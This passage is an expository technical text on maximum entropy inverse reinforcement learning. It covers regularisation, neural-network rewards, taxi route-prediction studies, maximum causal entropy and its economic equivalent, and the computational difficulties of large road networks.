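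Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for an expert who often visits one feature and completely avoids another. The two weights diverge to plus and minus infinity, and the exponentials become numerically unstable. They cap the size of the largest weight and scale all the weights down whenever it exceeds the cap. In their simulated highway task, with a single expert demonstration, the weights grew until they reached the cap. Further steps brought no significant improvement, and for ordinary MaxEnt IRL they could worsen performance by overfitting to accidents of the sample.

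A more common remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the likelihood. Ziebart and colleagues penalised the square of each weight in the cabbie study, where they had many specialised features. For the driver who never takes the toll road, if the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the toll weight, that weight stops falling at −3.1 and the model predicts the toll road on 6% of trips. The minutes weight changes too, so that a toll is equivalent to about 18 minutes. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the toll weight is −5.2, the predicted share is 1% and a toll is equivalent to about 23 minutes. Regularisation produces a usable prediction, but for a road that nobody took, the exchange rate between tolls and minutes depends on the analyst's choice of penalty.

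Some penalties follow from uncertainty about the averages themselves. An analyst who knows the average of feature j only to within εⱼ can require the model to come that close instead of matching it exactly. Citing the computer scientists Dudík and Schapire, Ziebart and colleagues note that maximising entropy under this looser requirement amounts to maximising

L(θ) − Σ εⱼ |θⱼ|.

The penalty is heavier for features whose averages are less certain, and it sets a feature's weight to exactly zero when the feature isn't needed to fit the data. The error in the feature averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so adding features requires relatively little extra data.

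Audiffren and colleagues also used trajectories of unknown quality from other people. They added a penalty that discourages weights that give very different scores to similar trajectories. In the highway task, adding 20 trajectories from other drivers improved on ordinary MaxEnt IRL when at least 15% of them came from drivers like the expert, but made the result worse when none did.

### Rewards from neural networks

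A linear reward can't represent every preference. For example, a driver might like a wide road when it is empty but avoid it when it is busy, and separate weights on width and traffic can't capture that. The analyst can add a feature for the combination, but has to anticipate the need for it.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) avoided this limitation in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a state's features as input and outputs its reward. The two passes stay the same. For each state, the analyst subtracts the predicted number of visits from the observed number, which gives the slope of the likelihood with respect to that state's reward. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for training networks, then calculates how each weight should change. A linear reward is the special case of a network with one output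 connected directly to the features.

The researchers tested this on small artificial maps with known rewards, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. On one map, every cell was red or blue, and its reward depended on the number of blue cells in the three-by-three block around it: positive for exactly four, negative for exactly five and zero otherwise. The reward is therefore hard to predict from any single cell's colour. The network recovered it accurately. The linear model failed, and so did an earlier non-linear method that builds new features by joining existing ones with "and". A third method, based on Gaussian processes, which estimate a reward from similar examples, needed many more demonstrations than the network to cover the 512 possible colour patterns.

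The network had less of an advantage on an easier map, where it needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian-process method to do equally well. It also overfitted slightly more when the researchers added irrelevant features. In another test, they gave it the raw map instead of prepared features, and it learned the useful spatial patterns itself but again needed more demonstrations. *Watch This* (2016) applied the same gradient to path planning in cities, with networks that combine information at several scales.

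Using neural networks also has theoretical drawbacks. The likelihood may have several peaks, so two fits from different starting points can end with different rewards. Gleave and Toyer add that a non-linear reward loses the original maximum-entropy justification, which relied on matching a fixed list of features, although the method still seems to work well in practice. The network also has no single weight that measures how much a toll matters to drivers. To find how drivers trade tolls against other features, an analyst has to compare the rewards of particular roads, and the answer may vary from road to road.

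### The Pittsburgh taxi study

The taxi study remains a good test of the linear method because it used real drivers and a real map. The 25 drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience. The researchers fitted GPS traces from over 3,000 hours of driving to the road map and divided them into about 13,000 trips by looking for stops. This is difficult with taxis because dropping off a passenger can look like waiting at a long red light. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular.

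Ziebart and colleagues used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing. The 22 features measured miles on each class of road and counted each kind of turn. They fitted one set of weights for all 25 drivers, comparing each trip only with "reasonably good paths". If some drivers liked motorways and others disliked them, the shared weight would show only a mild preference.

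| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | not available |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | not available |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | not available |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

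The 78.79% figure is the average share of a route's distance that the model matched, not the share of routes it predicted correctly. Even if a route counts as correct when at least 90% of its distance matches, the model was right on only 53% of trips.

MaxEnt IRL did significantly better than every alternative on all three measures. The fourth row helps to explain its lead over the action model. For that row, the researchers kept the action model's learned weights but predicted the route with the lowest total cost, as MaxEnt IRL does. This closed about 0.4 of the 1.5 percentage points between the two methods, and the rest presumably comes from better weights. Both gains are small compared with MaxEnt IRL's lead of more than six points over the fastest route, so most of the benefit came from learning what drivers care about besides time.

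The companion study added features for the time of day, the day of the week, and traffic reports of accidents, congestion and closures. It also had a separate feature for each road segment to account for whatever the other features missed. The average match rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips matched over at least 90% of their distance. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the companion study trained on 80% of the trips and tested on 20%.

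Ziebart and colleagues used each driver's destination to predict 55,725 decisions at junctions with more than one option. The best model based on counts of drivers' past choices there was right 86.2% of the time. MaxEnt IRL was right 91.0% of the time without information about time and traffic, and 93.2% with it. The counting models got worse when given a more precise destination, because few past trips had gone to exactly the same place. MaxEnt IRL avoids this problem because a trip to one destination also provides evidence about the weights used for all the others.

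### Predicting the destination

The same weights can help predict a driver's destination, using the ratio of partition functions described earlier. Ziebart and colleagues first tried this with five possible destinations around the city. The companion study posed a harder problem, with 1,881 test trips and no complete list of destinations. It compared MaxEnt IRL with a model based on counts and with Predestination, an existing system that assumes drivers take efficient routes across a grid. The table gives each model's average error in kilometres when given part of the trip, with one grid size for each of the two comparison models.

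| Model | 10% seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting model, 20 × 20 grid | 9.69 | 8.99 | 8.23 | 7.66 | 6.94 | 6.40 |
| Predestination, average location | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| MaxEnt IRL, most likely destination | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| MaxEnt IRL, average location | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

MaxEnt IRL's advantage is clearest early in the trip, and only when it predicts the average of the possible destinations, weighted by probability. That average may be somewhere nobody is going, such as halfway between the airport and the university, but it limits the size of the worst errors. After a tenth of the trip, picking the single most likely destination gives an error of over 11 kilometres, which is worse than the counting model's. By 60% of the trip, Predestination is slightly more accurate. Learned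 preferences therefore improve destination prediction less than route prediction, perhaps because simply assuming that drivers take efficient routes already rules out most of the places behind them.

### A replication in Porto

Snoswell and colleagues repeated the route experiment with taxi data from Porto, Portugal. Their map had 292,604 road segments, and their 14 features included whether a road had a toll. They trained on 13,551 trips and tested on 5,808. They also found that the algorithm published in 2008 only approximates the predicted averages in some settings. Ziebart confirmed this to them, and they wrote an exact version.

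The exact version predicted routes better than choosing the shortest path. The published algorithm did far worse than either, matching only about a tenth as much of the distance, and was no real improvement on random weights. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results unless the two implementations differed. One known difference is the restriction to reasonably good paths, which may have prevented the same failure in the original fit. The Porto results support the model, but they also show that fitting it depends heavily on computing the gradient correctly. If the predicted averages are wrong, the search stops at weights that don't match the demonstrations.

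## Allowing for chance in the environment

Under the formula exp(score)/Z, a person who picks an action also picks what happens next. That is accurate enough for a driver choosing roads, but a pilot controls only the stick, and gusts of wind also affect the flight. An analyst who wants to learn the pilot's preferences has to separate the effects of the wind from the pilot's choices.

### The 2008 approximation

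Ziebart and colleagues already had a way of handling chance in 2008. They imagined a list that fixes in advance where every action would lead. Once the list is fixed, nothing is random and exp(score)/Z applies as before. The probability of a trajectory is then an average over all possible lists, with likelier lists counting for more. There are usually far too many lists to average over, so the researchers assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every list. This gives

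P(τ) ≈ exp(score(τ)) / Z × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …,

which is the old formula multiplied by the chance of each transition.

Suppose someone can take a sure reward of 1 or bet on a fair coin that gives a reward of +4 for heads and −4 for tails. The bet's average reward is zero, so someone who wants a high average reward should usually turn it down.

| Trajectory | exp(score) | Chance of outcome | Product | Probability |
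|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reward | 2.718 | 1 | 2.718 | 9.05% |
| Gamble and win | 54.598 | 0.5 | 27.299 | 90.92% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.03% |

The formula gives the gamble a probability of 0.91. It also implies that the gamble wins 99.97% of the time, although the coin is fair, and that the average payoff is 3.73, although no way of choosing can average more than 1.

Both assumptions fail here. Z is 57.3 if the coin lands heads and 2.7 if it lands tails. Averaging properly over the two lists gives the gamble a probability of 0.48, but this is no more realistic, because it assumes a person who gambles 95% of the time when the coin is about to land heads and less than 1% of the time when it is about to land tails.

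The bias arises in the backward pass. Write V(s) for ln Z(s), which researchers call the soft value of a state, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a there. As Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, the approximation leads to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)).

The exponential makes the best outcome dominate the sum, so the gamble is worth 3.31 instead of 0. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, liken this to an agent that chooses the next state but receives a penalty for ignoring the true odds, equal to minus the logarithm of the state's probability. The penalty for heads is ln 2, or 0.69, which reduces its value from 4 to 3.31. A large reward can outweigh the penalty even when the outcome is very unlikely. A lottery ticket with one chance in a thousand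 of +10, and −1 otherwise, would be worth 3.1 even though it loses almost 1 on average.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes the same formula with a temperature τ, the reciprocal of the inverse temperature, and calls the optimism an artefact of the calculation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/τ).

The gamble is worth 0.78 at a temperature of 10, 3.31 at 1 and 3.93 at 0.1. The bias therefore grows as the temperature falls, so it is worst for people who choose most reliably.

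An analyst who uses the formula to infer a reward will misread cautious people. Suppose a long record shows someone gambling 27% of the time and winning half the bets. Whatever weight the analyst puts on money, the formula gives the gamble a probability of at least 49%. The weight that matches the person's average winnings is about 0.03, so the person appears to care very little about money. The analyst could add a feature for disliking gambles, but that feature would mostly compensate for the formula's error.

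Snoswell and colleagues derived the same formula as the exact solution to a different problem, minimising the divergence from a reference given by the transition probabilities. Their derivation is rigorous, but the bias remains, because staying close to the coin's odds still allows them to change. The algorithm published in 2008 is also inconsistent about which odds it uses. Its backward pass uses the favourable odds to give the gamble a probability of 0.91, while its forward pass counts wins at the real odds, so the algorithm predicts average winnings of 0.09 instead of 3.73.

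This treatment of chance did not affect the taxi studies, which modelled each turn as leading to a known road. In 2009 Ziebart and colleagues called their own treatment approximate and proposed a replacement. The recursion they printed that year averages Z over the possible next states, whereas the version they published in 2010 averages ln Z.

### Maximum causal entropy

The 2010 version holds the transition probabilities fixed and maximises only the uncertainty in the person's actions. Its measure of uncertainty is the causal entropy,

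H(A ‖ S) = −E[ Σ ln P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ],

where the sum runs over time steps. Each action may depend on the states and actions so far but not on later states, so the person can't react to a coin that hasn't landed yet. The task is to

maximise H(A ‖ S) subject to E[f(τ)] = F,

with action probabilities that add up to one in every situation and with P(s′ | s, a) given. In a Markov decision process whose features add up over steps, the solution is

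Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The analyst starts at the last step, where Q is the reward, and works backwards. The calculation now takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes and uses the logarithm of summed exponentials only for the person's choice of action. Replacing V(s) with the largest Q(s, a) would give the standard method for finding an optimal policy.

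The second and third equations follow from the same Lagrange argument as before, applied to one state at a time. The action probabilities maximise the average of Q plus the entropy of the choice, and the maximum is V(s).

In the example, the sure reward has a Q of 1 and the gamble a Q of 0, so the probability of gambling is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. The soft value of the choice is 1.31, the sum of 0.73 in average reward and 0.58 in entropy. Winning the gamble and losing it each have a probability of 0.13, although their scores differ by 8. A trajectory's probability no longer rises exponentially with its score when part of that score is due to luck.

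Rawat and Rust attribute the earlier bias to the use of trajectory entropy, which includes the randomness of the environment. Maximising this entropy favours gambles, because a coin toss adds ln 2 to it whether the agent or the environment tosses the coin. But with the coin's odds fixed, this would raise the gamble's probability only from 27% to 42%. The 91% comes from the freedom to change the odds. Levine shows that removing this freedom from the 2008 formulation is enough to recover the recursion above.

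The method reduces to the original model when nothing is random. Each action then has a single outcome, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Since V is ln Z, taking exponentials gives

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′),

the backward pass used for the three routes to work. Multiplying the action probabilities along a route gives

exp(r₁ + V(s₂) − V(s₁)) × exp(r₂ + V(s₃) − V(s₂)) × ….

The soft values in between cancel and the destination's is zero, which leaves exp(score − V(s₁)), or exp(score)/Z.

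The gradient is still observed averages minus predicted averages, and any local maximum of the likelihood is still a global one. But chance outcomes in the record can now distort the fit. Suppose someone gambles on three occasions out of ten and wins all three bets. The average reward is 1.9, which is higher than the expected average of any policy with a fair coin, so the weight on money would rise without limit and the model would predict that this person never gambles. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the problem goes away if the analyst computes both averages with the same transition probabilities. Each bet then counts as its expected reward of zero, the observed average is 0.7 and the weight is 0.85.

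They also proved that predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy keeps a forecaster's worst-case average loss as low as possible. The forecaster knows the past, the transition probabilities and the feature averages, and gives a probability to each possible action before the person acts. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the action the person then takes. In the worst case, an adversary chooses the person's behaviour, which can be anything that matches the feature averages.

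This follows from the recursion. The loss at each step is V(s) − Q(s, a), and when these losses are added up, the intermediate soft values cancel on average. The average total is V(s₁) − θ · F for every behaviour that matches the averages, so the adversary cannot increase the loss by switching between them. Any other forecast does worse if the person follows the maximum causal entropy policy. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, credits the underlying idea to the statisticians Grünwald and Dawid. The guarantee covers only prediction, and it holds even if the features omit what the person cares about.

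### Tests on simulated behaviour

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on a simulated helicopter. They added random noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five trajectories of 100 steps each. They inferred one cost function from these suboptimal flights with maximum causal entropy and another with maximum-margin planning. They then computed the optimal controller for each inferred cost function and judged it by the original cost function.

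The maximum-margin controller did badly, because no cost function makes the noisy flights optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations. This is bound to happen with quadratic costs, which penalise the square of each deviation, because the fitted policy is an optimal controller plus noise, and removing the noise can only lower the average cost. However, the experiment suited the method, since the demonstrator was itself an optimal controller with random noise. A human pilot who always corrects too late would be a harder test.

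Researchers used a pursuit game to compare maximum causal entropy with the older treatment of chance. Three simulated agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, and each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1. For each of six settings, the researchers trained both models on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on another. Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted the agents' actions better.

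In another simulation, a mechanic tested and replaced parts of a car that wouldn't start. The features were the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. Maximum causal entropy predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on counts of past actions, even when maximum causal entropy had only a tenth of the data.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* extends the principle to populations so large that each member responds only to the overall distribution of the others. It also replaces total reward with the long-run average reward per step. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies were close to the experts'.

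### The same formulas in economics

The simulated mechanic added random noise to the value of each action and then took the best one. Such behaviour looks random only to an observer who can't see the noise. Economists have modelled people in this way since the 1980s, when John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices. In these dynamic discrete choice models the person makes no mistakes. At each step the person takes the action with the highest

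Q(s, a) + ε(a),

where ε(a) is a private taste for that action at that moment. A driver who takes the scenic road on a sunny morning may be choosing perfectly, but an analyst without weather data sees only an occasional slow trip.

The usual assumption is that the tastes are independent across actions and over time and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The largest of several Gumbel variables is itself a Gumbel variable. If the variables are centred on v₁, v₂ and so on, the chance that all of them fall below x is

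Π exp(−exp(vᵢ − x)) = exp(−exp(−x) Σ exp(vᵢ)),

which is a Gumbel distribution centred on ln Σ exp(vᵢ). Once the tastes are shifted to average zero, the expected value of the best action is therefore ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), exactly the soft value. The chance that action a is the best one is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), exactly the maximum causal entropy policy.

Kang (2026) proves the equivalence step by step in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If the tastes have unit scale and average zero, the same reward produces the same values, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models, so no one can distinguish the models from a record of states and actions, however long it is.

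The entropy term now also has an economic meaning. It equals the average private taste for whichever action the person chooses. In the coin example, the person gambles only when their taste for gambling exceeds their taste for the sure reward by more than 1. When they gamble, their taste for gambling averages 1.31. Across all choices, their taste for the chosen action averages 0.58.

Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists assumed tastes follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent over time largely because these assumptions make the calculations manageable. Normally distributed tastes would give no simple formulas. Independence over time is often implausible. For example, a driver who takes a longer route every weekday to drop a child at school has the same private reason each morning, but the model treats it as a new, independent random draw each day.

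### Tastes, mistakes or ignorance

The formulas don't explain why the person's choices vary. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) lists three routes to the same choice rule: unseen tastes, the selection of a maximum-entropy distribution, and a bonus that the decision-maker gets for acting unpredictably. Rawat and Rust are sceptical of the bonus, since it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. They think a more natural explanation is that information takes effort to acquire. Matějka and McKay showed that someone who learns about the options only until it is no longer worth the effort can end up choosing by the same rule. Their result covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would mean keeping track of what the person has learned.

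Gleave and Toyer describe the randomness as mistakes, so the reward represents what the person was trying to achieve. In Jaynes's view, the randomness reflects only the analyst's ignorance. Ziebart and colleagues come close to Jaynes's view when they describe the utilities in their model as "potentials" for inferring a probability distribution over decisions. A year earlier, they had allowed for several sources of randomness at once, including information hidden from the observer and randomness in how people decide.

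The explanation for the randomness matters when someone uses the inferred reward to judge what is good for the person. Suppose a regulator bans the coin bet, leaving only the sure reward of 1. If the person gambled because of unseen tastes, having the choice was worth 1.31, and the ban leaves them 0.31 worse off. If every bet was a mistake, they were averaging 0.73, and the ban leaves them 0.27 better off. The recorded choices and the inferred reward are the same in both cases. If the randomness reflects only the analyst's ignorance, the model can't be used to determine whether the ban helps or harms the person.

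We can sometimes tell mistakes from tastes by looking at earlier decisions. Suppose the person first chooses between two doors. One leads to the sure reward of 1, and the other to the choice between that reward and the bet. The value of the second door depends on how the person expects to choose later.

| Why later choices vary | Value of the second door | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
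| Unseen tastes | 1.31 | 58% |
| Mistakes the person doesn't expect | 1.00 | 50% |
| Mistakes the person expects | 0.73 | 43% |

Maximum causal entropy predicts 58% because its soft values include a bonus for variety in later choices. Someone whose choices vary only because of mistakes has no reason to value that variety. The middle row corresponds to Ramachandran and Amir's action model, which Rawat and Rust classify as a model of optimisation error because its Q* is calculated on the assumption of perfect choices from the next step onwards. The randomness in maximum causal entropy can therefore be interpreted as mistakes exactly for a single choice, but only approximately for a sequence. The comparison also requires the analyst to know the rewards already, which is rarely possible without further assumptions, such as fixing the reward of one action in each state, as economists do.

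In practice, the way people use an inferred reward often determines by default whether variation in behaviour is treated as error. The helicopter researchers flew the optimal controller for the inferred cost function and discarded the noise, which was right because they had added it themselves. A navigation app that always recommends the highest-scoring route also treats variation in drivers' routes as error, even though some drivers may have had good reasons for going another way.

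## Computing over long horizons and large state spaces

The coin bet and the three routes to work are small enough to solve by hand. A real map raises three difficulties. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, the analyst has to solve the planning problem again after every change to the weights, and the partition function Z may be infinite.

### Adding up routes without listing them

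Suppose a driver passes through 50 junctions in a row, with a choice of three parallel roads at each one. There are 3⁵⁰ possible routes, or about 7 × 10²³, and a computer that scored a billion of them a second would need about 23 million years to find Z. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes Z one junction at a time. It adds up three terms at each junction, or 150 in all, so it gets the same answer almost at once.

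The shortcut works because routes rejoin and rewards add up. There are about 3.5 billion ways to make the first 20 choices, but they all lead to the same junction with the same roads ahead, so a single value of Z covers everything beyond it. Since exp(score) for a whole route is exp(score) for the first part times exp(score) for the rest, the analyst can sum exp(score) over the possible routes for each part separately, then multiply the two totals. Richard Bellman named this way of solving problems dynamic programming.

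When each action has a single outcome, one sweep over the map takes about one multiplication and one addition per action, or about 900,000 of each for the Pittsburgh taxi model. With random outcomes, the sweep also has to average over the possible next states. According to Rawat and Rust, a sweep takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions in each state and |S| is the number of states. For a model the size of the Pittsburgh one, that would be about 270 billion operations if any action could lead to any state. Most actions can lead to only a few states, so the actual number is usually much lower. A horizon of T steps takes at most T sweeps, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the horizon, while the number of routes grows exponentially.

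### States that hold more than a location

Dynamic programming loses its advantage when the rest of a trip depends on how the driver got there. If a city caps tolls at $6 a day, the price of the next toll road depends on what the driver has already paid, so the state has to include that amount as well as the car's location. With tolls in whole dollars, there are seven possible amounts and seven times as many states. The Pittsburgh model required a smaller expansion of the state. Its states were road segments instead of junctions, because counting left turns depends on which road the car was on.

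Other preferences require much larger states. For a driver who dislikes using any road twice, the state has to include the set of roads already used, and 50 roads have about 10¹⁵ possible sets. If the driver's choice depends on the entire route so far, no two routes share a state, and the analyst again has to handle all 7 × 10²³ routes. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, give hills as a practical example of a feature that doesn't simply add up over a route. A cyclist may care more about the steepest hill than the total climb, so the state would have to include the steepest hill so far.

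Models of a whole day are harder to compute than models of a single trip. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists what the state has to include: location, time of day, money and time left, activities completed or still required, and the circumstances of the person and household. If a small town has 1,000 places, the day is divided into quarter-hours, the person has five errands, each done or not done, and remaining money has ten possible levels, the model has about 31 million states. If two members of a household plan together, each with their own location, errands and money, it has about 10 trillion.

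An analyst can leave some of this out, but doing so may distort the reward. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a person seems to prefer staying at home but is really there for childcare.

Bellman called the underlying problem the curse of dimensionality. It is most severe when the state consists of continuous quantities. A helicopter's state might include its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, each with three components. Dividing each of these 12 variables into only ten levels gives 10¹² states, and using 20 levels gives 4 × 10¹⁵.

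A cleverer grid can't always solve this. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) that applies to every possible algorithm. With m continuous state variables, n continuous choice variables, a discount factor γ and a permitted error ε, the work needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as

(1 / ((1 − γ)ε))^(2m + n).

With 12 state variables and four controls, halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by 2²⁸, or about 270 million.

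The bound describes the hardest problems of a given size, and others may be far easier. The maximum causal entropy study needed no grid for its simulated helicopter, because the cost function was quadratic and the motion followed linear equations. The soft value is then a quadratic function of the state, so about 90 coefficients describe it exactly when the state has 12 variables.

Without such structure, the analyst can approximate the soft values with a neural network and adjust its weights until the values nearly satisfy the recursion. Some smooth functions of many variables need surprisingly few weights, but finding the best ones can be hard. Rawat and Rust also warn that the values may be far off even when the mismatch in the recursion is small. If γ is 0.99 and every value is too high by 100, the two sides of the recursion differ by only 1. That error doesn't change the predicted choices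 because it raises the value of every action equally, but errors that vary from state to state can change them.

### Solving the problem again after every update

The analyst has to rerun the backward pass for each destination after every change to the weights. If each of the 13,551 training trips in the Porto study had a different destination, 100 updates of the weights would take more than 1.3 million backward passes over a map of 292,604 road segments. Zimmermann and Frejinger add that if the weights depend on a traveller's age or income, the analyst also needs a separate calculation for each category of traveller.

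Economists call this the nested fixed-point algorithm. An inner loop solves for the soft values and an outer loop adjusts the weights. The algorithm is still the dominant method of estimating route-choice models, according to *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025). Transport researchers use the name "recursive logit" for the model that MaxEnt IRL uses on a road map, which treats each choice of route as a series of choices between roads.

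Researchers have found several ways to speed up the inner loop. The equation Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) is linear in Z, so the analyst can solve it for all places at once instead of sweeping repeatedly over the map. Because the roads and their rewards are the same for every destination, Mai and colleagues were able to handle all destinations with a single linear system. When the equations aren't linear, researchers often start from the solution to a similar linear problem and calculate only roughly until the weights are close to their final values.

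Zimmermann and Frejinger collected the times that various studies reported for fitting their models. The studies used different computers and amounts of data, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Choices studied | Number of links | Type of model | Weights | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car routes | 2,724 | Discounted | 3 | 0.08 |
| Car routes | 7,459 | Nested | 7 | 30 |
| Bicycle routes | 42,384 | Recursive logit | 14 | 1 |
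| Bicycle routes | 42,384 | Nested | 15 | 336 |
| Routes combining modes of transport | 127,873 | Recursive logit | 12 | 96 |
| Daily activities | millions | Mixed | 48 | 3 |

The bicycle study gives the clearest comparison because both of its models used the same map. The nested model allows the unseen tastes for similar roads to be related, which makes its equations non-linear. It took two weeks to fit, while the other model took an hour. The model of daily activities had by far the largest network but took only three hours. Its states include the time of day, which only moves forwards, so the network has no loops and one backward sweep is enough. The researchers also compared each person's day with a sample of alternatives instead of all of them.

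### When Z is infinite

A map with loops has infinitely many possible routes, as noted earlier, but this is often harmless. Zimmermann and Frejinger work through a network of four junctions with one loop, where each link's reward is minus its length. A lap has a length of 3.5, so each additional lap multiplies a route's exponentiated score by exp(−3.5), or 0.03. The routes without a lap contribute 0.206 to Z, and including all the others gives

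Z = 0.206 × (1 + 0.03 + 0.03² + …) = 0.206 / (1 − 0.03) = 0.212.

Routes with at least one lap get about 3% of the probability, and those with two or more get 0.09%.

A second loop can change the result completely. Suppose a junction has an exit with a reward of zero and two loops that lead back to it, each with a reward of r. There are 2ⁿ ways to go round n times before leaving, each with an exponentiated score of exp(nr). Adding them up gives

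Z = 1 + 2exp(r) + (2exp(r))² + (2exp(r))³ + ….

At r = −0.5, 2exp(r) is 1.21, so each term is larger than the one before and the sum is infinite. A sequence of ten laps has an exponentiated score of only 0.007, but there are 1,024 such sequences, and together they contribute 6.9. Sequences of twenty laps contribute 48. At r = −ln 2, about −0.693, every term is 1 and the sum is still infinite. For lower r, the sum converges to 1/(1 − 2exp(r)).

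| Reward per lap | 2exp(r) | Z | Average laps before leaving | Sweeps to get within 1% of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.213 | infinite | infinite | never |
| −0.7 | 0.993 | 146 | 145 | about 670 |
| −1 | 0.736 | 3.8 | 2.8 | about 15 |
| −2 | 0.271 | 1.4 | 0.4 | about 4 |

At −0.7, Z is finite, but the model predicts that the driver will go round 145 times, which is implausible. The calculation also slows down near the limit because the later terms shrink so gradually.

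For a whole map, the analyst writes the exponentiated rewards as a matrix M, which omits the destination. The entry in row i and column j is exp(r) for the road from place i to place j, or zero if there is no road. The entries of Mⁿ give the total exponentiated score of all n-step routes between each pair of places. For large n, these totals change by a factor of λ per step on average, where λ is the dominant eigenvalue of M. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) proves that the likelihood is well defined if λ is below 1 but not if it is above 1. Ziebart had noted the condition briefly in 2010. For the junction with two loops, M is the single number 2exp(r). For the network with one loop of three links, λ is exp(−3.5/3), or 0.31.

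Calculating λ for a large map can take a lot of computation, but λ is sure to be below 1 if, at every place, the exponentiated rewards of the outgoing roads add up to less than 1. At a junction with three equally good roads, this means each reward has to be below −ln 3, about −1.10. A map can fail this test at some junctions and still have a finite Z, since lower sums at other junctions may keep λ below 1.

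Because of this condition, an analyst can't start with all the weights at zero on a map with loops, as in the three-route example. Every road would then have an exponentiated reward of 1, and if each junction had two or more ways on, Z would be infinite before the fitting began. Multiplying all the rewards by a higher inverse temperature can bring λ below 1. For example, the loops with a reward of −0.5 cause no trouble at β = 2, because their scaled reward is −1. The problem is therefore greatest for people whose choices are erratic or whose preferences are weak.

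*Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022) describes how the search for reward weights can pass through weights with no finite solution, even when the starting weights and the true ones both have one. When the reward is linear in the features, the weights with finite solutions form a convex set, so a straight line between two of them stays inside the set, but an optimiser doesn't follow that line. Many researchers have avoided the problem by including only features people dislike, such as time and distance, and adding a fixed penalty for U-turns. This makes the calculation more reliable, but the model can't learn that a pedestrian enjoys walking through a park.

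Limiting the number of steps makes every sum finite, but the prediction may depend on the limit. In the example with a reward of −0.5 per lap, the predicted average is about 16 laps with a limit of 20 and about 35 with a limit of 40. Discounting also guarantees a finite solution. With a discount factor of 0.9, the driver leaves with a probability of 7% each time round and makes about 13 laps on average. Zimmermann and Frejinger note that discounting speeds up the calculation but changes the meaning of the reward, since a minute at the end of a trip counts for less than a minute at the start.

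Another approach is to exclude implausible routes, which avoids an infinite sum but requires a larger state space. The 2022 study on positive features restricts the network to a limited set of paths, which allows it to include features people like. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) enlarges the state to enforce restrictions on routes and proves that the solution is unique when costs are positive and discrete. In tests on artificial and real networks, the method made estimation more stable, especially where there were loops.

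### The Google Maps study

Barnes and colleagues, who built the Google Maps model mentioned earlier, faced all three difficulties on a worldwide road network. Their model had 200 million states. The 110 million training routes came from people using the app's navigation, and excluded trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres and covered about 100 road segments. The features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and road type.

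The reward had two parts. A neural network computed one from a road's features, and the other was a separate adjustment for every road segment in the world. These adjustments accounted for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. Training took 1.4 GPU-years, so a single graphics processor of the kind used would have needed almost a year and a half.

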